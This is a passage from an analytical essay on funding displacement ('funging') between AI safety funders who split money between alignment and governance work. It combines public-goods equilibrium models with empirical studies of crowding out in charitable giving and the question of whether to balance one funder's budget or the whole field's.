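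The gift is still worth making. At these totals, R values a governance dollar at one-sixth of an alignment dollar, so by the formula for displaced money, each new dollar is worth to R 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/6, or about 67 cents.

### When the convinced funder is larger

If R has $200 million instead of $50 million, the combined budget is $300 million, and R, with p = 0.9, wants to split it 270/30. Suppose H follows its alignment staff's advice and gives 80/20. R then gives 190/10, which brings the totals to 270/30. If H's board then orders a shift towards governance, to 70/30, R moves to 200/0. The totals are still 270/30, so the first $10 million of extra hedging has achieved nothing.

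The next $10 million does change the totals. When H goes to 60/40, R has no governance grants left to cut, so the totals become 260/40. H's own budget now matches its credence exactly, but almost 87 per cent of the field's money is in alignment, far above the 60 per cent that H wants. H therefore keeps moving money until its whole budget goes to governance, which brings the totals to 200/100.

H thinks Model A is more likely, but an outsider reading its grants at that point would conclude that it firmly believed in Model B. H is funding what it thinks is missing from the field.

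How close the combined allocation comes to what each funder wants depends on R's budget. In the next table, H has $100 million and p = 0.6 throughout, and R has p = 0.9.

| R's budget | R gives | H gives | Field totals | Share for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50/0 | 40/60 | 90/60 | 60% |
| 150 | 150/0 | 0/100 | 150/100 | 60% |
| 200 | 200/0 | 0/100 | 200/100 | 67% |
| 900 | 900/0 | 0/100 | 900/100 | 90% |
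| 1,400 | 1,350/50 | 0/100 | 1,350/150 | 90% |

Up to a budget of $150 million, R's money only increases the total, and H still controls the split between alignment and governance. Between $150 million and $900 million, R gives only to alignment and H only to governance. Neither can offset the other, so every extra dollar from R adds a full dollar to alignment. Past $900 million, R funds both sides and H loses control of the split. With R at $1.4 billion, H gives its entire $100 million to governance, but governance ends up only $10 million better off than if H had closed down. The other $90 million in effect goes to alignment.

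Cornes and Itaya found this pattern, with constant shares at either end and a range in between where size matters. A donor too small to run into diminishing returns should still give everything to one field. That field is alignment if p is above alignment's current share of the money, and governance if p is below it. A donor with p = 0.6 facing totals of 200/100 should give to governance, because alignment already has two-thirds of the money.

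### Why two funders who disagree cannot both fund both sides

In each of these examples with different credences, at least one funder gave to only one field. This is true whenever two funders have different credences. In equilibrium, no funder wants to change its grants given what the others are doing. A funder that gives to both fields must therefore value a dollar equally in either one, or it would move some money. So p/A = (1 − p)/B, which means that A/(A + B) = p. Since A/(A + B) has only one value, it cannot equal two different credences, and at most one of the two funders can give to both fields.

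Two funders cannot both hedge if they disagree at all, even if their credences are 0.60 and 0.61. With views that close, though, neither would suffer much from the result.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, prove the equivalent result for any number of participants. In their model, each participant reports a number, such as a reviewer's score, and wants the weighted average of the reports to match their own target. For funders, each report is the share of a budget that goes to alignment, each weight is that funder's part of the total budget, and each target is that funder's p. If all the targets differ, all participants except at most one exaggerate as far as the rules permit. The exception, if there is one, gets the average it wanted. Their loss function differs from the logarithms used here, but with fixed budgets it leads to the same moves,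 because in both cases each funder brings the field as close to its target share as it can.

The solution has a simple form. Line up the funders by p. Those above some threshold give only to alignment, and those below it give only to governance. A funder exactly at the threshold may divide its money. With four funders and $200 million it could look like this:

| Credence in Model A | Budget | Gives |
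|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 30/0 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 50/0 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 20/40 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 0/60 |

The totals are 100/100, which is the split the third funder wants, though it holds only 30 per cent of the money. If the second funder became certain of Model A, the totals wouldn't change, since it already gives everything to alignment. But if the third funder's credence rose to 0.6, it would split its money 40/20 and the totals would become 120/80. So a funder that wants to change the field's allocation by persuading another funder should talk to the one that divides its money.

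The chain that Cornes and Itaya describe works here too. If $10 million moves from the second funder to the fourth, the third funder shifts from 20/40 to 30/30, and the totals stay at 100/100. A donor who switches from an alignment charity to a governance charity may not know that a generalist foundation is about to reverse the switch.

Funders can also disagree about how much a single charity should receive. A donor once told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million in total, and the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had steered other donors to keep the total at $6.3 million, the donor's $1 million would have added nothing. If the donor had instead been willing to give whatever was needed to reach $8.3 million, GiveWell's lower figure would not have mattered.

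Letting one funder decide the mix is somewhat wasteful. That funder would lose little from a small shift away from its ideal division, while a funder with a different ideal might gain a good deal. Cornes and Itaya conclude that voluntary giving generally produces the wrong mix of public goods as well as too little of them. A different mix, together with a side payment, could leave both funders better off.

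### Why moving last gives control

A funder that acts last knows what the others have given and can top up either field. If the others have given a to alignment and the last funder has a budget of L, it can bring alignment's total to anything between a and a + L. If its target for alignment lies in that range, it can reach it, and changes in how the earlier funders split their money don't affect the final totals as long as the target stays within range.

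Suppose H has $100 million and p = 0.6, R has $200 million and p = 0.9, and whoever goes first divides its budget by its own credence. If R goes first, it splits its budget 180/20 (in millions). H responds with 0/100, and the totals are 180/120, which is H's ideal. If H goes first, it gives 60/40, R responds with 200/0, and the totals are 260/40. The beliefs and budgets are the same in both cases, but the order of moves shifts $80 million between the two fields.

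An early funder with enough money can protect itself by anticipating how the other funder will respond. H's 25/75 split in the first example kept R from restoring 90/60, even if R moved last. In this two-funder model, an early mover that fully anticipates the response does as well as it would in equilibrium. But it may have to split its money so unevenly that its own staff and grantees find the choice hard to understand. A small funder can't protect itself this way. For example, the convinced funder with $50 million loses to H however it divides its money.

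Large funders sometimes choose to give last. Open Philanthropy (2016) published notes from a conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali, which discuss the possibility that Good Ventures would fill any gaps left after individuals donated to GiveWell's charities. Individuals would then have less reason to give to those charities, and every funder would have some reason to wait.

In the standard theory, going first is often an advantage. Varian's *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* studies givers who can keep the money they don't contribute. An early giver can contribute little and leave the other to provide the rest, and if the keener giver goes first, the total may fall. If the two bid for the right to go first, the one who cares less about the good wins. Foundations with fixed AI safety budgets can't keep what they don't give, so in the model here they compete only over the mix of funding.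 People also resent being left to make up the difference. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* confirmed experimentally that totals are lower when people give in turn, but it found no advantage in going first, because some late givers punished low early gifts by giving less themselves.

### What the model assumes

The cancellation depends mainly on five assumptions: funders know the field totals, they respond quickly, grantees in a field are interchangeable, budgets are fixed, and funders care only about totals. We can test each assumption using the first example, where H goes from 60/40 to 50/50 and R cancels the change.

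If R never learns that H has changed its grants, it stays at 30/20. The totals become 80/70, and H's shift has its full effect. Suppose instead that R notices H's $10 million of new governance grants but not the cut to alignment that paid for them. R thinks the combined budget has grown to $160 million, so it gives 36/14 and undoes $6 million of the $10 million shift. Or R might take the new grants as the start of a larger move and prepare for H to give 40/60. It would then give 50/0, and the totals would be 100/50, leaving governance with less than it had before H tried to help it. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* shows that the same range of outcomes is possible in theory when givers' incomes are private, since the offset can be smaller than, equal to or larger than one for one. Funders do not need to know each other's beliefs to reach an equilibrium, however. Li and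 colleagues point out that participants can reach one by taking turns and responding only to one another's latest moves.

A hedge has more time to work when other funders respond slowly. If R makes three-year grants and only a third of its governance money becomes available each year, it can cut about $6.7 million in the first year, and the totals are roughly 87/63. The rest of H's shift lasts until the following year. For research that must be ready by a certain date, a year may be enough. R could make up for the delay by moving more money later, but only if later money can replace earlier money.

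Responding quickly also causes trouble when funders act at the same moment. Suppose H and R, both with p = 0.6, give 50/50 and 20/30. Alignment gets $20 million less than they want. Each moves $20 million to fill the gap, so the totals go from 70/80 to 110/40. Next year both may move the money back. Li and colleagues avoid this by having participants adjust one at a time, which foundations with similar budget calendars may not do.

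The third assumption is about what counts as the same kind of work. Suppose H spends its new $10 million on information security, and R, which funds legal and policy research, doesn't consider security a substitute for it. R now sees $140 million going to the work it tracks and wants $84 million of that in alignment. It splits its own grants 34/16 between alignment and governance, which replaces only $4 million of the $10 million that alignment lost. A hedge is therefore harder to undo when it pays for something the other funders don't consider a substitute for their own grants. Neutrality also requires, as Cornes and Hartley note, that a dollar buy the same amount whoever spends it. If H's governance team gets 50% more out of each dollar than R's, replacing $10 million of R's governance grants with H's adds as much work as another $5 million from R would, even though the dollar totals are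 unchanged.

A funder's AI safety budget isn't really fixed if the funder also supports other causes. If alignment or governance looks well funded, R may put money into global health instead, and then a gift from H changes total AI safety funding as well as how it is split. In the standard model, where givers can always keep their money, this effect is severe. Cornes and Hartley work out the case of ten givers, each of whom, acting alone, would put half of any extra dollar into the public good. When the group receives an extra dollar of income, total giving rises by only about nine cents (one dollar divided by eleven). With a hundred givers, it rises by about one cent. The two-field model can't produce this effect because every dollar has to go to one of the two fields, so it probably understates how much a gift displaces when a funder has many other causes.

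The assumption that funders care only about totals is perhaps the least realistic. Foundations have reputations, founding documents and staff who have spent years building up a programme. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, argued that the implications would be untenable if people cared about their own gifts only through the totals. The usual fix, due to Andreoni, is to assume that givers also get a "warm glow" from the gift itself. If R is attached to its governance programme and makes only half the predicted adjustment, it gives 35/15, the totals are 85/65, and half of H's hedge remains.

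A social rule could reverse R's response. Faias and colleagues describe Sugden's theory of reciprocity, in which people feel obliged to give what they should when they see others doing so. If R took H's even split as an example to follow, it would give 25/25. The totals would be 75/75, so H's shift of $10 million would have moved $15 million. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's theorem in a laboratory and found that redistribution left the group's total unchanged, although individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theorem predicts.

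## How much donors respond to one another in practice

No study has measured the funging rate among AI safety funders. Most evidence on how donors respond to one another comes from ordinary charities, where findings range from almost complete displacement to strong crowding in.

### Government grants and private gifts

The neutrality theorem implies that if donors cared only about a charity's total income, a tax-funded grant would displace private gifts dollar for dollar. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a meta-analysis by Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers, found crowding out in about two-thirds of earlier estimates and crowding in among the rest. An extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in private gifts in experiments, but 6 cents more in nonexperimental data.

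Part of the difference is that laboratory participants can usually see how much the experimenter has added to the common pot, while most donors to real charities don't know how much government money those charities receive. Real charities can also change how hard they fundraise, whereas the laboratory pot has no fundraisers.

Simple comparisons of government grants and private gifts can hide crowding out. After a natural disaster, governments and private donors both give more to the Red Cross, so grants and gifts rise together even if each grant displaces some gifts. In *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, Andreoni (2019) credits an early paper by Abigail Payne with recognising this bias. After correcting for it, Payne estimated crowding out of about 50 per cent, where a simple comparison had shown none.

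The correction made an even larger difference in Canada. *Crowding Oot* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) used the tax filings of more than 12,000 charities over up to 15 years. A simple comparison suggested that an extra dollar of government grants reduced private giving by one cent. The estimate rose to between 83 and 98 cents when the analysis used only changes in grants that followed from the party and seniority of members of parliament, which should have little to do with any one charity's appeal to donors. These estimates are imprecise (the 98-cent figure has a margin of error of about 67 cents either way), but they suggest that uncorrected estimates can greatly understate displacement.

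Reviewers still disagree about how much government spending crowds out donations overall. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence of crowding out. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, a review by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, covers four theories and concludes that none adequately explains the scattered results.

### Charities that stop asking

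Much of the displacement in these studies happens because charities cut their fundraising. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied about 8,000 American charities and found that a $1,000 government grant reduced private gifts by $727. Donors responded to the grant itself by giving about $45 more, but the charities spent $137 less on fundraising, which cost them $772 in gifts. Counting the money saved on fundraising, a charity ended up $410 better off.

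It seems odd to cut fundraising that brings in more than $5 for every dollar spent. Andreoni and Payne suggest that managers see fundraising as a necessary evil and that watchdogs mark charities down for spending on it. Many charities also set a yearly fundraising target and stop when they reach it.

The funging rate here is 0.73, although hardly any donors chose to support something else because of the grant. An alignment group that wins a large grant could have the same effect by applying to fewer funders or asking each for less. A funder can guard against this by asking the group to keep up its other applications. Andreoni and Payne propose a similar condition for government grants. Such a condition would work only where the charity's own behaviour causes the loss of other donations.

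Andreoni and Payne's Canadian data separate gifts by source, which makes them the closest thing to a measurement of how institutional funders respond to other funding. Each $1,000 of government grants reduced income from foundations and other charities by $170 to $300. Andreoni and Payne think these funders respond because they know a charity's finances well, while individuals see a government grant as a sign of quality and become slightly more willing to give.

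That reading relies heavily on a small effect. About $160 of the loss came from reduced fundraising, so the foundations' own choices account for only $10 to $140 of each $1,000. Foundations and other charities supplied about 27 per cent of these groups' private income and accounted for 20 to 31 per cent of the fall, so they don't look much more responsive than other sources. The groups were also tiny by AI safety standards, with average private income of about $49,000 a year.

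Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith examined over 5,000 applications to a British lottery-funded programme that worked more like a foundation's grant round, with a panel scoring each proposal and then choosing the winners. Some losing charities had scored about as well as winners, so the researchers could compare how the two groups' incomes changed. As Andreoni describes the results, the grants did not fully displace other income and seem to have increased it. The effect was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million and lasted well beyond the year of the award. Most applicants wanted money for a distinct new activity, which may be why other donors didn't treat the grant as a replacement for their own giving.

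### Warm glow and lead gifts

Andreoni's main explanation for incomplete crowding out is the warm glow mentioned earlier. In the standard model a donor's satisfaction is U(x, G), where x is the money the donor keeps and G is the charity's total income. Andreoni adds the donor's own gift, g:

U(x, G, g)

A donor who cares only about their own consumption and the total given to a cause treats someone else's dollar as a perfect replacement for their own. A donor who cares only about their own consumption and the size of their own gift ignores what others give. A donor who cares about all three offsets part of another's gift. Andreoni calls the satisfaction of giving "warm glow", but admits that the term leaves much unexplained, since donors could value their own gifts for reasons as different as pleasure and pride.

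Donors in an experiment at the Bavarian State Opera fell in this middle range. Huck and Rasul (2010, *Matched Fundraising*) sent 14,000 ticket buyers one of four letters asking for money for a youth project. Donors whose letter mentioned no other supporter gave €74.30 on average. When the letter said that an anonymous donor had already given €60,000, the average rose to €132, though the share of people who gave did not increase. The average was €101 when that donor offered instead to add 50 cents to every euro received, and €92.30 when the donor offered to add one euro.

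Suppose a donor wants the project to receive €132 as a result of their gift. If the lead donor matches every euro, this donor needs to give only €66. A donor moved purely by warm glow would still give €132. The actual average was €92.30, about 60 per cent of the way from €132 down to €66. So these donors gave less when the lead donor matched their gifts, but they did not cut their gifts all the way to €66.

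The same people gave far more when the €60,000 was already committed. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, found an even stronger response in Florida. They wrote to 3,000 households asking for money to help a university research centre buy $3,000 computers, and told each household that the centre already had 10, 33 or 67 per cent of the price.

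| Seed money | Still needed for each computer | Households that gave | Average gift | Raised from 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | 3.7% | $15.42 | $581 |
| 33% | $2,000 | 6.4% | $26.12 | $1,668 |
| 67% | $1,000 | 8.2% | $39.87 | $3,260 |

Households gave more than five times as much when seed money left the appeal with less to raise. They may have taken the seed money as a sign of quality, or as assurance that the centre would get its computer. Half the letters promised a refund if the appeal fell short, and this promise raised contributions by about a fifth, which suggests that assurance accounted for some of the effect.

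Large foundations need that assurance less, because most can finish a small project alone. It matters more for projects like the $30 million laboratory discussed earlier, which no single funder will pay for. Donors' responses also depend on their wealth. Huck's *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* describes a later experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, where matching raised total giving by 37 per cent because poorer donors are more sensitive to the price of giving.

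### Very large gifts and professional donors

Between 2020 and early 2024, MacKenzie Scott gave charities large, unrestricted gifts, many of them unexpected. In *Breaking the Mold*, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) surveyed the recipients, and 813 (43 per cent) responded. The median gift was $5 million, about 77 per cent of the recipient's budget for the previous year. If other donors cared mainly about unmet need, we would expect many of them to have stopped giving to these charities.

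About half of the recipients of MacKenzie Scott's gifts said the gift made fundraising easier, and roughly 13 per cent said it made fundraising harder, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 Things We Just Learned About MacKenzie Scott’s Giving*. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues also cite a five-year analysis of large unrestricted grants from the Ballmer Group, another American funder, which found that the feared damage to fundraising did not occur.

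These results are encouraging, but they come from grantees, not from the donors who might have given elsewhere. Scott's team had picked organisations with stable finances and experienced leaders, which would probably have raised money well anyway. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues could not check whether recipients with problems were less likely to answer. Fortune (2025) reported that the feared consequences had not appeared, "at least not yet". That caveat is sensible, since some groups still had to spend the money.

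Governments that give foreign aid resemble AI safety funders more closely than opera-goers do. They are few, employ professional staff, and can see much of what the others give. *Darlings and Orphans* (Davies and Klasen, 2019) found that governments give more to a country when other governments do, mostly within the same year. The effect was especially strong for large donors and for already favoured countries. *Herding in Aid Allocation* tried to leave out disasters, where a rush of donors is welcome, and still found about as much herding as in financial markets. It found little or none among multilateral donors.

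*Inertia and herding in humanitarian aid decisions* compared the United States, Britain and the European Commission from 1995 to 2008, and found large differences in how much other donors influenced each of them. An average funging rate for AI safety might hide similar differences. Donors that make similar decisions may also be reacting to the same news or sharing the same interests, so herding can overstate how much one donor's grant causes another's.

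### What grantees and fund managers report

Among funders close to AI safety, most of the evidence is anecdotal. The founder of Legal Impact for Chickens, an animal charity, noticed little funging in its first two years. Raising money usually made it easier to raise more, partly because certain large grantmakers prefer groups with other supporters. One small funder turned the charity down, in part because it had raised too much, but larger gifts outweighed that loss. The founder acknowledged that an established charity might find the opposite.

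A grantee can't easily judge how much its donors respond to one another, since it sees the grants it receives but seldom learns how large they would otherwise have been. Displacement can also happen without any funder rejecting an application, and without anyone noticing. For example, a private gift might cover one month of a charity's costs, so the charity asks EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund for one month less at the next round. The fund then has a little more for the weakest application it is willing to support.

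A donation can displace grantmakers' time as well as their money. The same person once allocated grants for both EA Funds and Open Philanthropy. An observer concluded from that person's comments that funging was high, though perhaps below 100 per cent, because a very large donation to EA Funds could distract them from allocating Open Philanthropy's money. If that delays Open Philanthropy's grants, the donation adds less than its full amount to that year's total. AI safety funders with more money than their staff can allocate could easily have this problem now.

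### The debate over GiveWell's $1 billion

In July 2026, people argued over whether other donors should deliberately give less to GiveWell because of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion grant to it. One reader, who manages a fund for mid-stage health charities, wanted GiveWell's other donors to give elsewhere that year and return later if GiveWell again needed money. If any donors took this advice, part of Coefficient Giving's grant would replace their donations rather than add to them, which is funging.

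The reader who objected, a GiveWell employee speaking personally, said that earlier that year many people had assumed GiveWell could give away only about $500 million to $600 million. When GiveWell expected more money, it quickly found more projects and roughly doubled its plans. The employee was also giving a good deal to other global health work, because donors might prefer small organisations for reasons unrelated to whether GiveWell could use more money.

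The fund manager answered by citing GiveWell's record. GiveWell's grants had stayed at around $400 million a year, apart from a dip in 2023. It had granted less than it received from 2021 to 2023, about as much as it received in 2024, and almost certainly less again in 2025. By the middle of 2026 it had already granted about as much as in all of 2025, but donations had jumped too.

Both of them could be right. GiveWell's capacity evidently grows when it expects more money, so a gift may not displace anything permanently. But if its income keeps exceeding its grants, the next donor's gift will sit unspent for a time, and the first effect of funging will be delay. The head of Fortify Health, a nutrition charity that GiveWell has funded, worried instead that a grantmaker in a hurry may favour large organisations that can absorb money quickly, leaving smaller ones for other donors to support.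 He still welcomed the grant and acknowledged his own interest in the matter. Nobody in the exchange had figures on how many donors changed their giving.

### When Good Ventures left

Good Ventures provided something closer to a test of how donors respond to one another in 2024, when it decided to leave a few areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking. These included wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp, and research on whether digital minds could have moral standing. It also stopped planning to enter new causes in the near term.

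When a funder leaves, it can become clear whether its money had been displacing other donors' money. If another donor pays for the work as soon as Good Ventures leaves, then Good Ventures had been displacing that donor's money, whereas if nobody does, it had displaced nothing.

The research group Rethink Priorities felt the effects within months, and they varied from one programme to the next.

| Work | Money after the exit |
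|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' research on insect welfare | The Navigation Fund, another foundation, agreed to sustain it through 2026 |
| Its other invertebrate and wild-animal projects | No secure funding |
| Its research on digital minds | Some new money, but no long-term commitment |

Good Ventures, which had created the funding gap, eventually became one of the funders filling it. By October 2025 it was again willing to support work on digital minds and had become open to more right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case.

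Dustin Moskovitz had wanted others to take over. He said that each extra area took his attention as well as his money, and that he would rather someone who felt strongly about insects led that work. Open Philanthropy likewise expected the remaining opportunities to look better to other funders. Those opportunities probably did look better to them, but a good opportunity still needs a funder who believes in the cause and has someone to assess the grants.

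Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had a similar experience earlier. Open Philanthropy declined to support its work beyond the forum, including Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help more donors give to such causes. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was already a large donor in the area, and some saw him as a natural replacement. Lightcone still stopped working on the programme, largely because of the cut.

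Foreign aid donors have shown the same reluctance on a larger scale. The United States has repeatedly imposed and lifted the Global Gag Rule, which denies family-planning aid to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. *Filling the “decency gap”?* found that no other donor filled the gap, and that only Greece and New Zealand, both small donors, responded significantly to American allocations.

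The Good Ventures case is weaker evidence than a true experiment. Good Ventures dropped areas it found hard to defend or had little conviction about, and other funders may have shared its doubts. The account of Rethink Priorities' losses comes from inside the organisation, which was appealing for support. If Good Ventures cut its grants for mainstream alignment research, more funders would have the staff and inclination to fund that work instead.

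### From ordinary charities to a dozen funders

AI safety funders know far more about one another than the donors in most of these studies do, because they share grantees and ask applicants who else might fund them. In that respect they are more like participants in laboratory experiments, where displacement averaged 64 cents on the dollar, than like households that receive fundraising letters. But laboratory participants can change a contribution at once, while a foundation needs staff to find a new grant and a board to approve it. The slow and partial response to Good Ventures' exit suggests that these limits matter a good deal.

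Well-informed funders should also be less swayed by one another's grants. I expect this to weaken crowding in but not end it, because a funder short of staff has good reason to rely on another's investigation. The British lottery grants and the experience of Legal Impact for Chickens both suggest that early money attracts more funding to small or new organisations. For an established alignment group with several committed supporters and a published budget, the last few million dollars of that budget seem much more likely to displace another donor's money.

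All of this concerns money reaching a particular charity. A funder hedging between Models A and B cares about the total reaching a field, and the funging rate for a charity can differ widely from the rate for its field. Suppose the foundation gives $10 million to a governance group and other funders respond by giving that group $6 million less. The funging rate for the group is 0.6. If those funders spend half of the $6 million on other governance work, governance as a whole gains $7 million, and the rate for the field is 0.3.

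Few studies trace displaced money to the cause that receives it. Andreoni and Payne expect most of what foundations withdraw from one charity to stay within the charitable sector, but their data do not show which causes receive it. *Do Government Expenditures Shift Private Philanthropic Donations to Particular Fields of Welfare?* (De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues, 2018) compared whole fields and found no link between government spending on a field and how much people gave to it. Those were mostly ordinary donors, who weren't trying to hold a field at a target share of funding. A foundation that has such a target and tracks total funding could still undo much of another funder's hedge.

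## Whether to balance one funder's budget or the whole field's

When R put $200 million into alignment in the earlier example, H gave its entire $100 million to governance, although it thought Model A more likely. H was balancing the field totals and left its own budget lopsided. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The total amount of work reduces the risk, whoever pays for it.
2. An extra dollar does less good as the total for its field grows.
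3. So a funder should choose the grants that bring the field totals closest to the balance it prefers.
4. So a funder that wants a hedge may be right to give everything to the side that others neglect.

Ariel Simnegar makes this argument in *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)*, with an example about investors. Alice and nine other managers each invest $1 million and will share the profits equally. Alice wants 70 per cent of the total in stocks and 30 per cent in bonds, but the other nine buy only stocks. Alice should put her whole $1 million into bonds, even though she wants the overall portfolio to hold more stocks than bonds. Simnegar believes that work on the long-term future does more good in expectation but, on the same principle, donates only to animal welfare because it is further below the share it ought to have.

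In 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, Benjamin Todd turns this into advice for a whole community, such as effective altruism. He says members should list the opportunities good enough for the community to support, work out the ideal division of people and money among them, and then do whatever moves the community closest to that division. Owen Cotton-Barratt recommended much the same for AI safety in a 2017 talk. He said people should discuss how likely each scenario is, how much they could affect it and how fast returns diminish, and then each correct the community's departures from the ideal division. The talk is mainly about when advanced AI will arrive, but it tentatively extends the method to accidents and misuse, which are close to Models A and B.

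A field can be hedged even if each person in it bets on a single model of AI risk. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, wanted research teams to work under different assumptions, so that at least some of those assumptions would probably turn out to be right.

### Hedging one's own record

A donor who splits their own money may be trying to avoid achieving nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor choosing between two charities, each with a 50 per cent chance of doing no good. Splitting the gift cuts the chance of total failure to perhaps 25 per cent. But if one charity is expected to do slightly more good per dollar, splitting also lowers the expected good, and the people the charities serve don't benefit from the donor's peace of mind.

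Two donors who each avoid risk can do worse together than two who ignore it. For example, each donor might choose between saving two lives for certain while causing a small harm, and a gamble that saves either four lives or none, where exactly one of the two gambles will pay off. If both donors gamble, they are certain to save four lives in total. If both choose the certain option, they also save four lives, but they cause the harm twice.

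Models A and B resemble those gambles if exactly one model is right. Suppose two foundations have $50 million each, and running a second programme costs a foundation $2 million. If both split their money to be sure of funding the right problem, each field gets $48 million. If one funds alignment and the other governance, each field gets $50 million. One foundation will then have spent everything on the wrong problem, but a board that cares only about the risk from AI should accept that.

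Greaves and colleagues say only that caring about the difference one makes oneself isn't pure benevolence, not that it is immoral. *Better difference-making views* replies that some versions of this concern avoid these problems, for example by not always comparing an option with doing nothing.

### When it matters who pays

The first step of the argument works well for investments. Todd advises donors to avoid Facebook shares if a larger donor already holds many, since a share earns the same return whoever owns it. Grants are less interchangeable. For example, a think tank that advises legislators on regulating AI companies would lose credibility if one of those companies paid for most of its work. One reader of Simnegar's post pointed out that large funders can do better where judging a project takes long consultation with experts, or where a project needs a large, guaranteed stream of money.

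Grantees are also vulnerable when they depend on one donor. 80,000 Hours suggests that no donor cover more than half of a charity's budget. Its earlier article, *The value of coordination*, suggested a third. If R pays for all alignment work and H pays for all governance work, every grantee gets its whole budget from one donor, which exceeds both limits.

These objections mostly change how H should count R's money. If a governance group can use R's dollar only half as well as H's, H should count R's dollar as 50 cents and then balance the totals as before. Dependence on one donor is harder to account for with a discount. That dependence gives H a reason to keep some money in alignment groups that R could otherwise close by changing its mind, and gives R a reason to keep some in governance groups that depend on H.

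### Projects that need a minimum sum

Returns don't always diminish. For the $30 million laboratory, $20 million from two funders buys nothing until a third adds $10 million, so their money is a reason for the third to join them. If the third funder sees the first $20 million and concludes that the field has had its share, it will miss a chance to get a whole laboratory for a third of the price.

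*The value of coordination* compares such cases to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only rabbits alone. It argues that these cases are rare in practice, because people who can talk to each other will agree to hunt the stag, and that the greater danger is that nobody has noticed the opportunity to work together.

In a large field with hundreds of grants, these thresholds probably average out, and the field as a whole has diminishing returns even though some projects do not. The thresholds matter more in a small field such as the study of AI-enabled concentration of power. A funder with $2 million left for such a field may do better to fill the gap in one organisation's budget than to move the field's total funding slightly closer to the ideal level.

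### Which total, and whose ideal

A funder that balances totals has to decide whose money counts. One of Simnegar's readers was considering projects to safeguard democracy for the sake of the long-term future. Almost nobody within effective altruism funded such work, but in the world at large it looked like a big, well-funded area. Model B raises the same difficulty. Governance and security may look neglected if H counts only AI safety funders, but alignment looks neglected once H includes what governments and companies spend on computer security. H should count money to the extent that it buys the same work, but that takes judgement, and H could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

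According to *Solving problems not building empires*, charities, and sometimes funders, often overstate how much of a field they cover, so founders of new charities hear that an area is taken when it isn't. A funder that adjusts its grants to offset reported totals would move money away from the areas where coverage is overstated.

Todd's method also assumes that the community can agree on an ideal allocation. For a community whose members agree perfectly about priorities, Todd suggests 40 per cent for the most effective area, 23 per cent for the next one or two, and the rest for research into priorities, neglected areas and safe bets, while warning that any of these figures could easily move by ten points. Funders split between Models A and B don't agree on priorities, so if each corrects the field towards its own ideal, they work against each other.

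Offsetting looks much less harmful when donors simply support different things. In an example from *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023), one donor has $900 for charities A, B and C, and another has $100 for C and D. If each splits their money evenly without considering the other's gifts, A and B get $300 each, C gets $350 and D gets $50. Once the donors respond to each other, the second gives everything to D, so A, B and C get $300 each and D gets $100. Brandt and colleagues prove that donors who take turns will always approach a single stable division like this, provided they can see what the charities receive. The proof also covers the logarithmic returns used here for H and R. But a stable division between H and R can still leave one of them far from what it wants.

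### Updating or offsetting

Simnegar's critics raised the more basic problem that the nine managers who bought only stocks may have had good reasons, and Alice counters their choice without asking what those reasons were. Similarly, if other funders spend heavily on alignment, H has a reason to give less to alignment, because it is already better funded, but also a reason to put more credence in Model A.

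Suppose R announces that it will split its $200 million budget 180/20, in line with its credence of 0.9. H has $100 million and a credence of 0.6, so without R it would split its money 60/40. How H should split its money now depends on how much it trusts R's judgement.

| How H treats R's view | H's new credence in Model A | H gives | Field totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.60 | 0/100 | 180/120 |
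| Averages it with its own | 0.75 | 45/55 | 225/75 |
| Treats it as entirely separate evidence | 0.93 | 99/1 | 279/21 |

The last row assumes that both funders started at 50 per cent and then saw unrelated evidence. H's evidence favoured Model A by 1.5 to 1 and R's by 9 to 1, so together they favour it by 13.5 to 1, which gives a credence of about 93 per cent. The two effects cancel when H's credence rises to 80 per cent, and H then splits its money 60/40, as it would have done without knowing about R.

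The last row will rarely apply, because AI safety funders read many of the same papers and talk to the same people. Averaging seems closer to right for two funders of similar competence. H would then still give more than half its money to governance, but far less than the full $100 million that pure offsetting would require.

Grants are also poor evidence of what a funder believes when funders offset one another, as H's 0/100 split showed. H should therefore ask R for its reasons before changing its mind. Sometimes those reasons have little to do with the merits of the work. When Good Ventures withdrew from wild animal welfare and digital minds, the reader who had defended the nine managers saw no problem with others filling the gap, because Good Ventures had wanted fewer battles and had not concluded that those areas deserved less money.

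That reader also gave a more extreme hypothetical, in which 100 managers have equal budgets. Fifty want only stocks, and the other 50 want half stocks and half bonds. If each manager follows their own view, 75 per cent of the total goes to stocks. If the second group offsets the first by buying only bonds, stocks fall to 50 per cent of the total, which is the split that group wanted. The reader thought 75 per cent was the right answer if the two groups were equally likely to be correct.

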